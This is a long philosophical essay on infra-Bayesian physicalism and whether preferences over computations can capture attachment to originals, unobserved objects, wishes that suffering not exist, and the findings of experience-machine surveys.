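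The last row shows that the replay was unnecessary. The first thirty years were already fixed when she lived through them, and the recipe doesn't require the same piece of gold to be there throughout the history. This also weakens the translation of "made by hand". A factory ring of a new design still doesn't qualify, but a factory's exact copy of a ring that some jeweller once made would count as continuing the handmade ring's history.

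Under the doctrine about existence in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a computation exists if it is instantiated "anywhere in the universe in any way". Where the history happened and which object went through it make no difference under this doctrine, but the woman cares about both.

### A friend of twenty years

The value of a friendship is easier to express as a preference over computations, because much of what makes a friend irreplaceable is in the friend's mind. The valued program can include both people's memories, promises and private jokes. A stranger with the same wit and kindness would respond differently to a remark about a holiday twenty years ago, so the stranger does not continue the shared history. A preference for this program therefore captures much of what Kolodny wanted.

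If a friend of twenty years died in the night and a double with all of the friend's memories took over in the morning, the history of the friendship would continue without a break. Kolodny's account suggests that the double never shared those twenty years. But some philosophers think that a person survives if their memories and character continue in the right way, and on their view the double might be the friend. Few people would say the same about a replica of a ring, since a ring has no memories to pass on.

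The friend and the double could also both be alive. Once they have different experiences, there are two continuations of the same friendship. Under the best-history rule, only the better one affects the loss, so an agent could neglect the old friend without increasing its loss, as long as its friendship with the double went well. A rule that added up the benefits of different histories would give the agent a reason to maintain both friendships. Neither rule would favor the old friend for having been there from the start.

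### Why the theory doesn't count copies

Kosoy and Appel can't avoid these results by counting runs and telling them apart, because the manifest facts only cover whether the world fixes an output. Once one ring has fixed an output, a second ring can't make it more fixed. Kosoy told Filan that it doesn't matter whether the universe runs one copy of an agent on a given input or 80. But if the universe runs the agent on the sight of a red room and also on the sight of a green one, both runs count in the theory.

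Kosoy leaves out the number of copies because there is no obvious point at which two copies become one. She compares two servers in separate rooms with one machine that calculates every byte twice. One can turn the first case into the second in small steps, starting by moving the servers into one room. Thicker wires raise the same problem, since one could think of a thick wire as two thin ones carrying the same signal.

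*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a moral view based on the same reasoning. If the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined, that number can't matter, so copying a painful experience onto a second computer doesn't add to the pain in the world. The essay also describes a tension between this view and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. The tension is presumably that if repetition never matters, it is unclear why a likely outcome should matter more than an unlikely one.

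Another essay, *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, points out that an experimenter can offer two bets to two ordinary computers but only one to a double-thick computer. One could therefore count computers by whether they can act, or break down, separately. Two servers in different rooms are then clearly two, because one can burn while the other keeps running. The machine that calculates each byte twice remains a borderline case, but that doesn't rule out clear cases. Similarly, a quarry obviously has more heaps of sand than a sandpit, even though nobody can say how many grains make a heap.

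### Whether the argument reaches the ring

Even if Kosoy is right that there is no fact about how many times a computation is run, this does little to undermine attachment to particular things. The woman cares about which ring she has, and the number of copies matters only to how much value there is. She can agree that a second run of her wedding day would add nothing to the world and still want her own ring back from the sea.

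One could make a similar argument about the ring itself. A jeweller might enlarge it with a little new gold, replace half of it after an accident, or melt it down and cast it again. At some point it becomes unclear whether it is still the same ring. Electrons are also indistinguishable, so it makes no sense to ask whether the ring still has the electrons it had at the wedding. By Kosoy's reasoning, perhaps there is no fact about whether it is the same ring, and the owner's attachment to it rests on a confusion.

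This conclusion is too strong. The woman probably uses "this ring" to mean an object that has followed a continuous path from the jeweller's bench to her finger, not a set of electrons. Whether an object has followed such a path may sometimes be unclear, but the duplicate clearly has not, since it was made in a company's workshop while the original lay on the seabed. A loss function over physical histories could give intermediate numbers to the unclear cases, such as 0.5 for a ring with half its gold replaced. Defining it would require a way to identify rings in whatever physics turned out to be true, which is the bridge-rule problem again, and Kosoy's argument about copies adds little to that problem.

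### A forgery that nobody discovers

A computationalist can also try to explain the attachment without granting that the object matters in itself. A ring brings back memories of a wedding, a painting's documents give its buyer a reason to trust the seller, and an old friend knows things about us that nobody else does. Memory, trust and relationships are computations. If provenance matters only through them, preserving them preserves what people really wanted. This would explain why a duplicate disappoints the woman when she knows about it, and why nobody minds which of two identical screws holds up a shelf.

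An undiscovered forgery is a good test of this reply, because everyone's memories and relationships seem to continue as before. In practice, most forgeries have further effects. In the 1930s, Han van Meegeren painted new pictures in the style of Vermeer, and experts accepted them as genuine and even superior. Irvin notes that the figures in one of them have deep-set, hollowed eyes, much like those in photographs of celebrities from that decade, and that this probably helped the fakes succeed. Van Meegeren also forged Frans Hals and Pieter de Hoogh, so the real painters seemed to share features that were actually his. Irvin argues that an undetected forgery can distort people's understanding of many other works. A computationalist can count this as a harm, since it consists of false beliefs and mistaken judgements.

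That explanation does not cover a perfect copy of an existing picture, because nobody would learn anything false from it about how Vermeer painted. Elliot imagines that someone secretly replaces his Vermeer with an exact replica, and he holds that he has lost something of value without knowing it. If the thief then burns the original and nobody ever finds out, the owner's pleasure, his trust in the dealer and his conversations with visitors all continue unchanged. If provenance matters only through its effects on people's minds, the owner has lost nothing, so anyone who agrees with Elliot has to reject the computationalist's reply.

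A computationalist can still count an undiscovered theft as a harm by valuing a program that covers the room as well as the picture. The program takes the room's state each evening and whatever happens overnight, and returns the room's state in the morning. The owner wants a history in which the picture hangs there undisturbed. On the night of the theft, the world runs the program with a thief in the room, and nothing determines what it would have returned for a quiet night. The undisturbed history therefore ends there, and the loss rises to 1 although nobody has noticed the theft.

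But the gap is only one night long. Suppose the thief left the room exactly as it would have been without the theft. If a computer somewhere simulated the room that night without the thief, it would supply the missing output, and the replica on the wall would supply the output for all later nights. The undisturbed history would be real again, and the loss would return to 0. But the owner would still have a copy and the Vermeer would still be ash, so it is hard to believe that a few hours of computing would have restored what he lost.

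## Objects nobody observes and things people want not to exist

A flower on a remote hillside may grow and die without anyone seeing it, and some people would still prefer that it existed. A reward defined over observations can't express this preference, because the agent observes the same things whether or not the flower exists.

A loss over manifest facts can express a preference about an object nobody observes. Suppose a program takes the state of a flower on an unseen hillside and a day's weather, and returns the flower's state the next day. If the program's output were different, the flower's petals would be different, and Kosoy's test doesn't require anyone to look at them. Now suppose an agent can scatter seed on the hillside, which adds 0.1 to its loss. The rest of its loss is 0 if the world runs a thirty-day history that ends in bloom and 1 if it doesn't. If the seed is sure to grow,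 scattering it gives a total loss of 0.1 instead of 1. An agent that cares only about its observations wouldn't scatter the seed, because it would never see the flowers.

A simulator that draws the flower only when someone looks is a harder case. The table compares it with the real hillside.

| World | Days of growth that the world fixes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A flower grows and nobody comes | 1–30 | 0 |
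| A simulator draws flowers only for visitors, and nobody comes | none | 1 |
| A visitor comes on day 30, and the simulator shows a stock picture | none | 1 |
| A visitor comes on day 30, and the simulator then works out all thirty days | 1–30 | 0 |

The second row gives the result that someone who cares about the flower would want. The last row is stranger. Kosoy told Filan that one can think of a physical state in her theory as a whole history of the universe, so the theory doesn't take into account when a computation happens. Thirty days of growth that a computer simulates in one second on the last afternoon count as much as thirty days of growth on the hillside. Someone who wanted a flower to be there all month would say that there was no flower for most of it.

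Caring about the unseen flower also doesn't require computationalism. A loss defined over physical histories can include the flower, and so can a loss defined over the things in a person's model of the world. The flower is a reason not to define the loss over observations, but it gives little help in choosing among the alternatives.

### Facts the agent already knows

The manifest-facts test gives an awkward result when the agent knows a program's output in advance. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a bud opens and 0 if it stays closed, and under the agent's hypothesis the output is already known to be 1. If the world did not run this program, the physical facts would be compatible with both outputs, so α would be {0, 1}. The bridge transform tests this α by changing the output to 0. α allows the change, but the hypothesis rules out an output of 0, so the transform rejects {0, 1} and leaves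 only α = {1}. The program therefore counts as running even if the hillside is bare rock.

Partial knowledge of a program's output still restricts α. If a program returns a stem's height as 1, 2, 3 or 4 centimetres, and the agent knows that the height is at least 3, then α can't include 1 or 2. Kosoy and Appel also prove that adding a mathematical fact to the agent's hypothesis before applying the bridge transform gives the same answer as restricting the result afterwards. So a fact that the agent works out during its life is as manifest as one its designers built in.

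So the world counts as running a garden if the agent knows the garden's every state. Usually the only way to know exactly how a detailed garden would grow is to run the program. An agent that has done so has run the garden in its own memory, which is another case of a simulation counting as much as the original. But some programs have shortcuts. Anyone who has learned how a glider moves in the Game of Life knows where it will be after a million steps on an empty grid, without calculating the steps in between. By the test, the glider's whole flight is then manifest. An agent that wanted gliders to exist, and understood them this well, would already have what it wanted before any grid contained one.

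This problem remains even if agents come to agree about which facts are manifest, as Kosoy and Appel hoped they would. Suppose an AI knows every future state of a gardener's roses and the gardener doesn't. Once she learns what the AI knows, she should agree that the world fixes those states. The two then agree that the roses count as real whether or not anyone plants them, even though the gardener wanted someone to plant them.

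The loss function could use only programs whose outputs nobody can know without growing the plants or simulating them in full. This would exclude the easy cases, but whether a program has a shortcut is often an unsolved mathematical question, and discovering a shortcut shouldn't end someone's wish for a garden.

### How much detail it takes to harm someone

The same rule seems better when the program is a person in pain. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses it to explain how an agent with values over computations could avoid mindcrime. According to Ogren, such an agent may use rough methods to narrow down how someone would respond to an experience. But if running a simulation detailed enough to determine the exact response would incur a large loss, the agent would avoid it.

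Suppose a program computes a patient's response to an operation without anaesthetic, and 990 of its 1,000 possible outputs are agonized. An AI can learn from medical textbooks that the response would be one of the 990. That fact is then manifest, but 990 outputs are still possible, so the world hasn't run the program in full. If the AI then works out exactly what the patient would think and feel, only one output remains possible, and according to this theory the patient has suffered the operation.

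This distinction between knowing that something hurts and making it hurt is sensible, but it doesn't settle the cases in between, such as an AI that has narrowed the responses to two. Kosoy and Appel allow for computations that the world only partly realizes, so a loss function could rise gradually as the possibilities shrink. Someone would have to choose how steeply it rises, and the number of remaining outputs is a poor guide to how much anyone feels.

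The AI also needs a loss function that is higher when the patient's program runs than when it doesn't, and the 2021 theory can't provide one.

### Why the 2021 theory can't oppose a computation

Many ordinary values are wishes that something not exist, such as torture, famine or oil on the beach. The monotonicity principle rules out the obvious way to express such a wish, which is to assign a loss of 1 to worlds that run the bad program and 0 to worlds that don't. The principle follows from two other features of the theory.

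The bridge transform never rules out the possibility that a program is running. Suppose a candidate belief passes the transform's test, and we alter it so that the world fixes more outputs. The altered belief also passes. When the test changes the programs' outputs, more cases contradict the manifest facts and are removed, but the theory allows any hypothesis to lose cases this way. So for every passing belief in which a program isn't running, there is another in which it is.

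Kosoy and Appel want this because a closer look at the world should narrow the agent's uncertainty and never contradict what it believed before. Kosoy gave Filan the example that such an agent can't be certain there aren't things below the level of quantum fields that encode many suffering humans.

The agent also plans for the worst case. If it dislikes a program, the worst case for every action is that the program runs.

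Suppose someone is about to start a simulation of a person in agony, and an AI can prevent it. The loss is 1 if the simulation's program runs anywhere and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 if the AI intervenes. An agent with ordinary probabilities might give the program a 0.9 probability of running if it does nothing and 0.05 if it intervenes. Its expected loss is 0.9 for doing nothing and 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 for intervening, so it intervenes. The 2021 agent assumes that the program runs somewhere in either case. Its loss is then 1 for doing nothing and 1.1 for intervening, so it does nothing.

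A designer can still write down a loss function that breaks the principle, but this achieves nothing. By Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 3.1, the agent will have the same expected loss as if its loss function were

L_max(y, α) = max L(y, α′), over every α′ that contains y and lies within α.

A smaller α′ means more outputs are manifest, so the agent treats each world as if it were the worst world that runs at least as much computation. L_max always satisfies the monotonicity principle, so the agent behaves as though its designer had respected the principle.

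### The red room and the green room

Kosoy explained the principle to a reader with a simplified example. An agent has no memory and cares only about two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Write R for the program in which it chooses an action after seeing the red room, and G for the same with the green room. The world may run neither program, only R, only G, or both. The monotonicity principle then requires:

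- L(neither) ≥ L(R)
- L(neither) ≥ L(G)
- L(R) ≥ L(both)
- L(G) ≥ L(both)

Running neither program must be no better than any other option, and running both must be no worse. The inequalities don't compare R with G, so the agent may much prefer the green room to the red one.

Now suppose the red room is a torture chamber. A person might rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as existing only in the green room, not existing, having one copy of themselves in each room, and existing only in the red room. The table shows example numbers for this ranking and the results of applying the formula for L_max to them.

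| Programs that run | The person's loss | The loss the 2021 agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| R (torture) | 1 | 1 |
| G (pleasant) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent will still leave the red room for the green one, since that lowers its loss from 1 to 0.6. But it won't give up anything to stop existing instead of being tortured, or to prevent a second copy from entering the red room while the first is in the green one.

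An AI that follows the 2021 theory can have a reason to remove something bad only if something good would take its place. It can have a reason to cure someone's illness because it wants the healthy life to run, or to clean a polluted river because it wants the program of a clean river to run. Filan asked Kosoy about two programs, one that is a happy person and one that is someone who wishes not to exist. Kosoy confirmed that the agent can't want the first to run and the second not to.

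### Death, extra worlds and four ways to respond

For a selfish agent of this kind, death is the worst possible outcome, and an additional copy of itself can never make things worse. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome. Kosoy added that creating another world with no causal connection to ours can never be a net negative. Such an agent can't think that a world full of misery would be better left uncreated, although many people think so. (Kosoy and Appel suspect that an AI with such a loss function would still usually act well.)

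In 2021 they offered four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The one they ranked highest was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. There was no evolutionary reason for us to be, and it took people centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human preferences might therefore need an extra part that predicts, for example, which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This may be right about humans, but if their values need a privileged point of view, then preferences over computations alone don't capture those values.

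They also considered that the formalism might be wrong. One easy way to avoid the principle would be to keep only the beliefs in which as few programs run as possible. They warned that the theorems about looking at the world more closely would then no longer hold, and they expected the change to damage the agent's ability to learn.

Another response is to reinterpret a preference for death as a belief about what follows it. No agent has died before, so a reasonable agent will never be certain what follows. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it doesn't have to rank death as the worst outcome. Someone who would rather die than be tortured could then be described as not fully believing that death is the end. This seems wrong about most people who have that preference, many of whom are sure that nothing follows. It is even less convincing for someone who wishes that a stranger weren't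 in pain.

Finally, Kosoy and Appel suggested that we might accept the odd consequences and adopt them as correct.

About a year later, in a review posted under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the conflict between the principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that every solution she knew of "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". When a reader asked how the theory could describe humans, who can easily imagine things worse than death, her short answer was that she didn't know.

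One reader of the review defended the principle with an evolutionary argument that they admitted was speculative. The reader argued that our ancestors had to avoid certain situations almost no matter what, so evolution gave us parts devoted only to escaping intense suffering. These parts can sometimes make a person prefer not to exist, but the reader considered this a side effect of a crude mechanism that evolution wouldn't have produced with unlimited computing power. The argument has the same weakness as the evolutionary explanations of our reaction to Nozick's machine, because a person can endorse a preference on reflection even if it arose by accident. It also concerns only the wish to end one's own existence, whereas a parent who doesn't want to bring a child into a life of agony isn't trying to escape anything.

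### Whether the problem comes from planning for the worst

In April 2023, a critic argued that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to the monotonicity principle. If so, dropping the physicalist part of the theory isn't enough to avoid the principle. The critic considers values on which the badness of an event grows more slowly than the number of times it happens. At one extreme, torturing an exact copy of someone who has already suffered the same torture adds no further badness. As a compromise, badness could grow with the logarithm or the square root of the number of copies. The critic thinks many people hold a view of this kind, and that a good decision theory should be able to represent it.

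These values cause trouble for an agent that plans for the worst. If badness is the square root of the number of victims, preventing the only case of torture reduces badness by 1. If the agent can't rule out 10,000 identical cases beyond its reach, preventing the one within reach reduces badness by only √10,001 − √10,000, or about 0.005. If the number of cases it can't rule out has no upper limit, the benefit of preventing one shrinks towards zero. An agent for whom every case is equally bad doesn't have this problem, because preventing one does the same amount of good however many other victims there are.

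Kosoy takes the extreme position that exact repetition adds nothing, so one hidden run of a program removes all the benefit of preventing another. Her refusal to count copies and her worst-case planning are each defensible, but together they leave an agent with no reason to prevent a computation it dislikes.

### The conservative bridge transform

Ogren's 2025 article removes the monotonicity principle with a new operation, which he calls the conservative bridge transform and bases on an earlier proposal by Kosoy. The operation does roughly what the 2021 article had called a cheap escape.

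The new transform starts from the set of candidate beliefs that the 2021 transform returns. One candidate ranks above another if we can turn the lower into the higher by moving probability towards cases in which the world leaves more outputs open. The transform keeps only the maximal candidates, those with nothing above them. It then applies every possible change of outputs to these, discards the cases that contradict the manifest facts, and fills in the gaps so that the result is again a proper set of beliefs. Kosoy describes the effect as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must.

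The lamp whose colour depended on a program's output shows the difference. The 2021 transform allowed the probability that the program runs to be anything from 0.7 to 1, while the conservative transform gives only 0.7. Suppose an agent has a loss of 1 if the program runs and can disconnect the lamp, at a loss of 0.1, so that its colour no longer depends on the output.

| | Leave the lamp connected | Disconnect it |
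|---|---|---|
| Worst expected loss, 2021 transform | 1 | 1.1 |
| Worst expected loss, conservative transform | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Only the agent that uses the conservative transform will disconnect the lamp. It can also prefer death to torture, or a world with fewer people in pain, if its loss function ranks the outcomes that way.

Ogren defines which beliefs about programs and manifest facts are acceptable. The main requirement is that a belief can't assign high confidence to a program's output unless something runs the program. He then proves that the conservative transform always produces an acceptable belief and can produce every acceptable belief, including beliefs that certain programs aren't running. Applying the transform a second time changes nothing. Mixtures of acceptable beliefs are also acceptable.

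Another of his theorems concerns programs that depend on each other. Suppose a computer will simulate a drought only if a forecasting program predicts one. If the agent is sure of this link, the forecasting program must be running, at least in part, because otherwise nothing in the world could determine whether the simulation starts. Ogren regards these results as weak evidence that the new definition is natural. That seems about right, because they show that the definition is well behaved but not that an agent using it will be correct about which programs run.

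### What a closer look can overturn

The 2021 warning still applies. Suppose a small animal lives in the hillside's soil, and a program S models its nervous system and returns 0 or 1. A coarse theory of physics describes only the hill's outline, which is the same for both outputs. A finer theory also describes the soil, which differs depending on the output. Under the coarse theory, the 2021 transform leaves open whether S is running, and the finer theory settles that it is. The conservative transform implies under the coarse theory that S isn't running, and the finer theory reverses that answer.

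Ogren acknowledges a similar failure in a footnote. He imagines a program with two possible outputs and a universe with only one possible physical state. Under the conservative transform, the program counts as not running if the agent knows nothing about the output, but as running if the agent knows that the output is 1. Extra information should rule possibilities out, but here it introduces one that the agent had excluded. This is the same problem as the case of known facts, with a worse consequence. Knowing a program's output could only lower the agent's loss under the 2021 theory, but under the new one, an agent that wants the program not to run can increase its loss just by learning the output.

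How serious this is depends on the agent's prior. An agent that considered only the coarse theory would ignore the animal in the soil. A more cautious agent might give the finer theory a probability of 0.05, and would then count the animal's suffering as an expected loss of 0.05. Most people do something like this. They can't prove that nobody is suffering below the level of quantum fields, but they have no particular reason to think anyone is, and they don't let the possibility affect their plans. The new transform allows this attitude, which seems a clear improvement for anyone trying to describe human values. But the agent's caution now has to come from its prior, not from the transform.

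Kosoy thinks the old principle was partly right about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't learn with confidence that a program isn't running, and this limits what anyone could prove about how well the agent will do. An agent that wants a world without torture could therefore believe it had succeeded but never confirm it.

Wanting certain programs not to run also makes it harder to learn by experiment. In a sketch of what learning might mean in this theory, Kosoy argues that an agent can't in general learn safely about the physical world, because some mistakes are irreversible. It can learn about programs if it has enough computing power and can ignore the side effects of running them. An agent that objects to certain programs can't ignore those side effects, because running one is what it wants to avoid. Ogren recognizes that a fear of mindcrime might prevent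 an agent from learning, and suggests that the agent could disregard any mindcrime committed on a single trusted computer. The theorems might then still hold, but anyone simulated on that computer would be unprotected.

Dropping the principle also reopens work that relied on it. Kosoy told Filan that in her treatment of quantum mechanics, the worst case is the one where the fewest computations run, which is true only because of the monotonicity principle. Several proofs in the later article on the subject also use the principle, and Ogren lists redoing the analysis without it as a research direction.

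### Suffering and pollution

Even with the conservative transform, some negative wishes translate better than others. The wish for no suffering translates well if minds are computations, because a simulated person in agony is then really in agony. A loss function that rises whenever that person's program runs, whether in a brain or on a chip, therefore matches what someone who wants no suffering should want.

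Pollution is different. Suppose the agent's loss rises when the world runs a program that models a river full of industrial waste. A factory that dumps waste into the river causes the program to run. So do scientists who run an accurate simulation of the same river, perhaps to work out how to clean it up. The agent's loss rises in both cases, although the simulation doesn't make the water any dirtier.

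A designer could try to avoid this by penalizing only programs that include creatures who suffer from the waste. The scientists' model would then be acceptable as long as it represented the fish by a few numbers. This penalty would capture the wish to protect the fish and the people downstream, but not the wish for a river to be clean even if nothing lives in it.

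## What experiments show about the wish for reality and for originals

The gardener who insists on physical roses is an invented character, and the arguments about her matter less if few people share her wishes. Philosophers have surveyed people about Nozick's experience machine, and psychologists have offered people duplicates of things they value. Most people who read Nozick's story prefer reality, but the share who do changes a great deal when the story changes. Nobody designed these surveys to distinguish a wish for physical reality from a wish that the right computations run.

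### Staying out of the machine and staying in it

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 story to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy. Sixty-six of them (84%) preferred to live in reality. Some of their reasons had little to do with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine had ignored a condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out of the machine every two years.

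In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine story. He gave American undergraduates who had never studied philosophy a story in which they learn that they have been connected to a machine by mistake. They can stay connected and forget being told, or "go back to your real life" (quoted in the 2022 blog post *a response to experience machine*). The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for three versions.

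| What students read about their life outside | Chose reality | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is virtual. Psychologists call a preference for the way things are "status quo bias" when good reasons don't fully justify it.

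The encyclopedia contrasts the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13% who would leave De Brigard's, and attributes the difference to this bias. But the 13% comes from the prison version, and people would want to avoid prison even without the bias. A fairer comparison is the version that says nothing about life outside, in which 54% chose reality. If people cared only about pleasure and familiarity, it is hard to see why so many would leave the only life they had known for one they had been told nothing about.

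Each group also had only 24 students. If exactly half of all students preferred reality, chance could easily produce a result anywhere from 30% to 70% in a group that small. The prison result clearly differs from the others, but the difference between 54% and 50% could easily be due to chance.

### How much of the refusal is status quo bias

Experiments outside philosophy provide good evidence for status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling out a survey. Only about 10% swapped when offered the chance, although roughly half should have wanted to if receiving an item had not affected their preferences. In a study of two groups of electricity customers, about 60% of each group preferred the mix of price and reliability that the researchers labelled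 as their current one, and only 6% wanted the other group's mix.

To reduce the bias, Weijers asked students to choose for a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he will forget having chosen. Of nearly 80 students, 54.5% said the machine would be best for Boris, whereas 16% had accepted Nozick's offer for themselves.

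Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, breaks this rise into steps. Rewriting the story to remove distractions added 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last step directly addresses the status quo, though asking about a stranger may also weaken attachment to one's own life. So status quo bias probably explains between 12 and 24 points of the roughly 40-point rise. Even the 12 points are uncertain, because in an earlier run 75 of 124 students chose the machine with the equal split and 45 of 93 chose it without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

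About 45% still chose reality for Boris, even though it meant considerably less pleasure for him. This fits the view that many people care about both reality and pleasure but differ in how they weigh them.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rach Cosker-Rowland tests that explanation by changing Boris's story so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

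This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants had to pick one life and could not answer that the two were equally good. Weijers and Nicholls call this the freebie problem: if people can have reality without giving anything up, anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that it matters should choose it. Cosker-Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. These explanations are better evidence than the 90%, though they don't show how much pleasure anyone would give up for reality.

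### Losing reality or losing people

Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that De Brigard's students were reluctant to lose particular people and places. In his own survey of people from many backgrounds in two countries, 71% chose to stay in the machine when leaving meant starting life anew. De Brigard had found that 59% chose to stay in a similar version that stressed how different life outside would be.

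Weijers has sometimes treated the wish to keep one's actual family as a bias, arguing that it would be irrational to prefer them to a simulated family that provides the same or better experiences. But this assumes that only experiences matter, which is what the experiment was meant to test. On G. A. Cohen's view, a wish to keep the valuable things one already has can be a reasonable value, so some of what these studies count as status quo bias may not be a bias.

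*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports two further surveys on the role of relationships. In one, 140 American adults read about a machine that would make life vastly more enjoyable. It serves only one person, who would interact with no real people, only with enhanced versions of favourite people and some new ones. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. In the other survey, 101 people read the same story but were also told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not they accepted. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

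Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. The 26-point difference supports him, since the second story changes only what the participant would have by staying outside. But the 68% are also awkward for a computationalist, because they accepted companions whom the story describes as not real people, although they could have made real friends outside. At least on a questionnaire, many people seem willing to give up having a real person on the other side of a friendship for enough enjoyment.

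The remaining 32% might want new friends, familiar places or contact with reality itself. To separate these motives, Weijers imagines that every other human has vanished and that one can either stay in familiar physical surroundings or enter a machine that simulates one's old relationships. He expects most people to choose the machine, but reports no survey results for this case.

He also looked for personal traits that predict the choice. In the survey of 140 people, each additional point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, lowered the odds of staying out by about 37%. People who had recently felt depressed were also more likely to accept. He warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, and neither pattern was clear in the second survey.

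### A pill, and a test of philosophers

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with a less alien alternative, a pill that has a similar effect on how people feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% of their participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The encyclopedia objects that the pill changes a person's feelings without changing their perception of the world. Someone who takes it still has a physical garden and actual friends, but may feel happy on occasions that call for grief. The higher acceptance of the pill therefore fits a desire for contact with the world, but it also fits a simple dislike of tanks and electrodes.

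Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers handle these stories better than other people. He found that philosophers' answers to different versions were inconsistent, though only slightly less so than laypeople's. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople justified their choice in ways that ignored or embellished the story. One philosopher wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. That reason seems reasonable in everyday terms, but he was supposed to set such things aside under the terms of the story.

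In 2021, Inglis ran a study at a Chinese university that removed the simulated world from the scenario. Participants considered a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant pleasure and nothing else. Only 5.3% thought it a good future that we should try to bring about. This counts against the view that people care only about pleasure, but it doesn't show how people value simulated gardens or friends, because the scenario had no gardens or friends of any kind.

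### Copies of toys and paintings

Experiments on duplicates test the wish for originals separately from the wish for reality, because both the original and the copy are physical. In 2008 the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to convince young children that a machine could copy objects exactly. Children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were deeply attached to than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above its copy, but showed no such preference when the object was valuable because it was made of silver.

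These comparisons suggest that the children cared about the history of particular things, and make it unlikely that they simply distrusted copies or wanted to keep whatever they had. A general status quo bias would apply to a favourite toy too, as it does to mugs and chocolate bars.

Adults show a similar preference. In five experiments published in 2012, George Newman and Paul Bloom asked people about imaginary cases of duplicating an object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. They found that people value original artworks above perfect duplicates mainly because the original is the product of a unique creative act and because the artist physically touched it. Opinions about a painting's value may also reflect what other buyers would pay, so they are weaker evidence of personal attachment than a child's refusal to part with a blanket.

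These results are a bigger problem for computationalism about value than most of the experience machine surveys, because a loss function over computations can't favour a toy over its perfect copy, or the wedding ring over its duplicate. Defenders of the view could reply that the children's preference rested on a mistaken belief that the copy lacked some hidden quality. But people can care that a particular artist touched an object, which is a fact about its past, without believing that the object has a hidden quality.

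### What the machine stories leave out

The surveys about machines are harder to interpret, because computationalists and people who want physical reality disagree only about simulations in which the friends think and the roses grow. The table shows how each study described the people and things in the machine.

| Study | Were they running, or mere appearances? |
|---|---|
| De Brigard, 2010 | Left open: participants learned that their lives had been virtual, but not whether their friends had minds |
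| Weijers, Nozick's story | Left open, though the story suggests appearances |
| Weijers, Boris | Left open for other people; Boris's own actions are only apparent |
| Cosker-Rowland | Left open, though relationships only "felt" real |
| Hindriks and Douven | The pill leaves actual people and things in place, while the machine replaces the user's contact with them |
| Löhr | His variations on the same scenarios don't compare running companions with apparent ones |
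| Weijers, 2018 | Companions are not real people; the story doesn't say how much of them a computer works out |

Even the last of these doesn't specify what the machine computes. A machine that provides "interesting, enlightening, and exciting interactions" has to compute how a companion would answer an unexpected question. But some participants may have imagined recordings, and others a very capable program.

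In 2011, Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". Students in 2012 read instead that it only felt that way, and that users "didn't really do these things". A computationalist should find the second machine much worse, because the user's own mind no longer makes the choices. Yet the share choosing the machine for Boris fell only from 60% to 54.5%, a change that chance could easily explain with groups of this size. The students came from different years and may not have noticed the new wording, so this is only a hint that people don't pay close attention to which computations run.

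Virtual worlds that people already use come closer to the missing case. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. Their companions there are often real people at their own computers, so only the setting is virtual. This shows that people can value a friendship without sharing a physical place, but not that they would give up physical places altogether, since they can log off and return to them.

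### An experiment that would separate the two wishes

A better survey would vary the setting and the companions independently. Each participant would read about one of four lives that feel the same from the inside. The setting would be physical or simulated, and the companions would either have complete minds or only play back prepared lines. The invented ratings below, out of 10, show how people with different values would rate each life.

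| Life | Cares only about experiences | Cares which computations run | Also wants a physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world, ordinary friends | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Simulation, friends with complete minds | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Physical world, robots playing recordings | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Simulation, images playing recordings | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Comparing how people rate ordinary friends and recordings would show whether they care about anything beyond their own experiences. The comparison between the top two rows matters most. If people rate the simulation lower even though their friends there are fully conscious, they want something that a preference over computations can't easily express.

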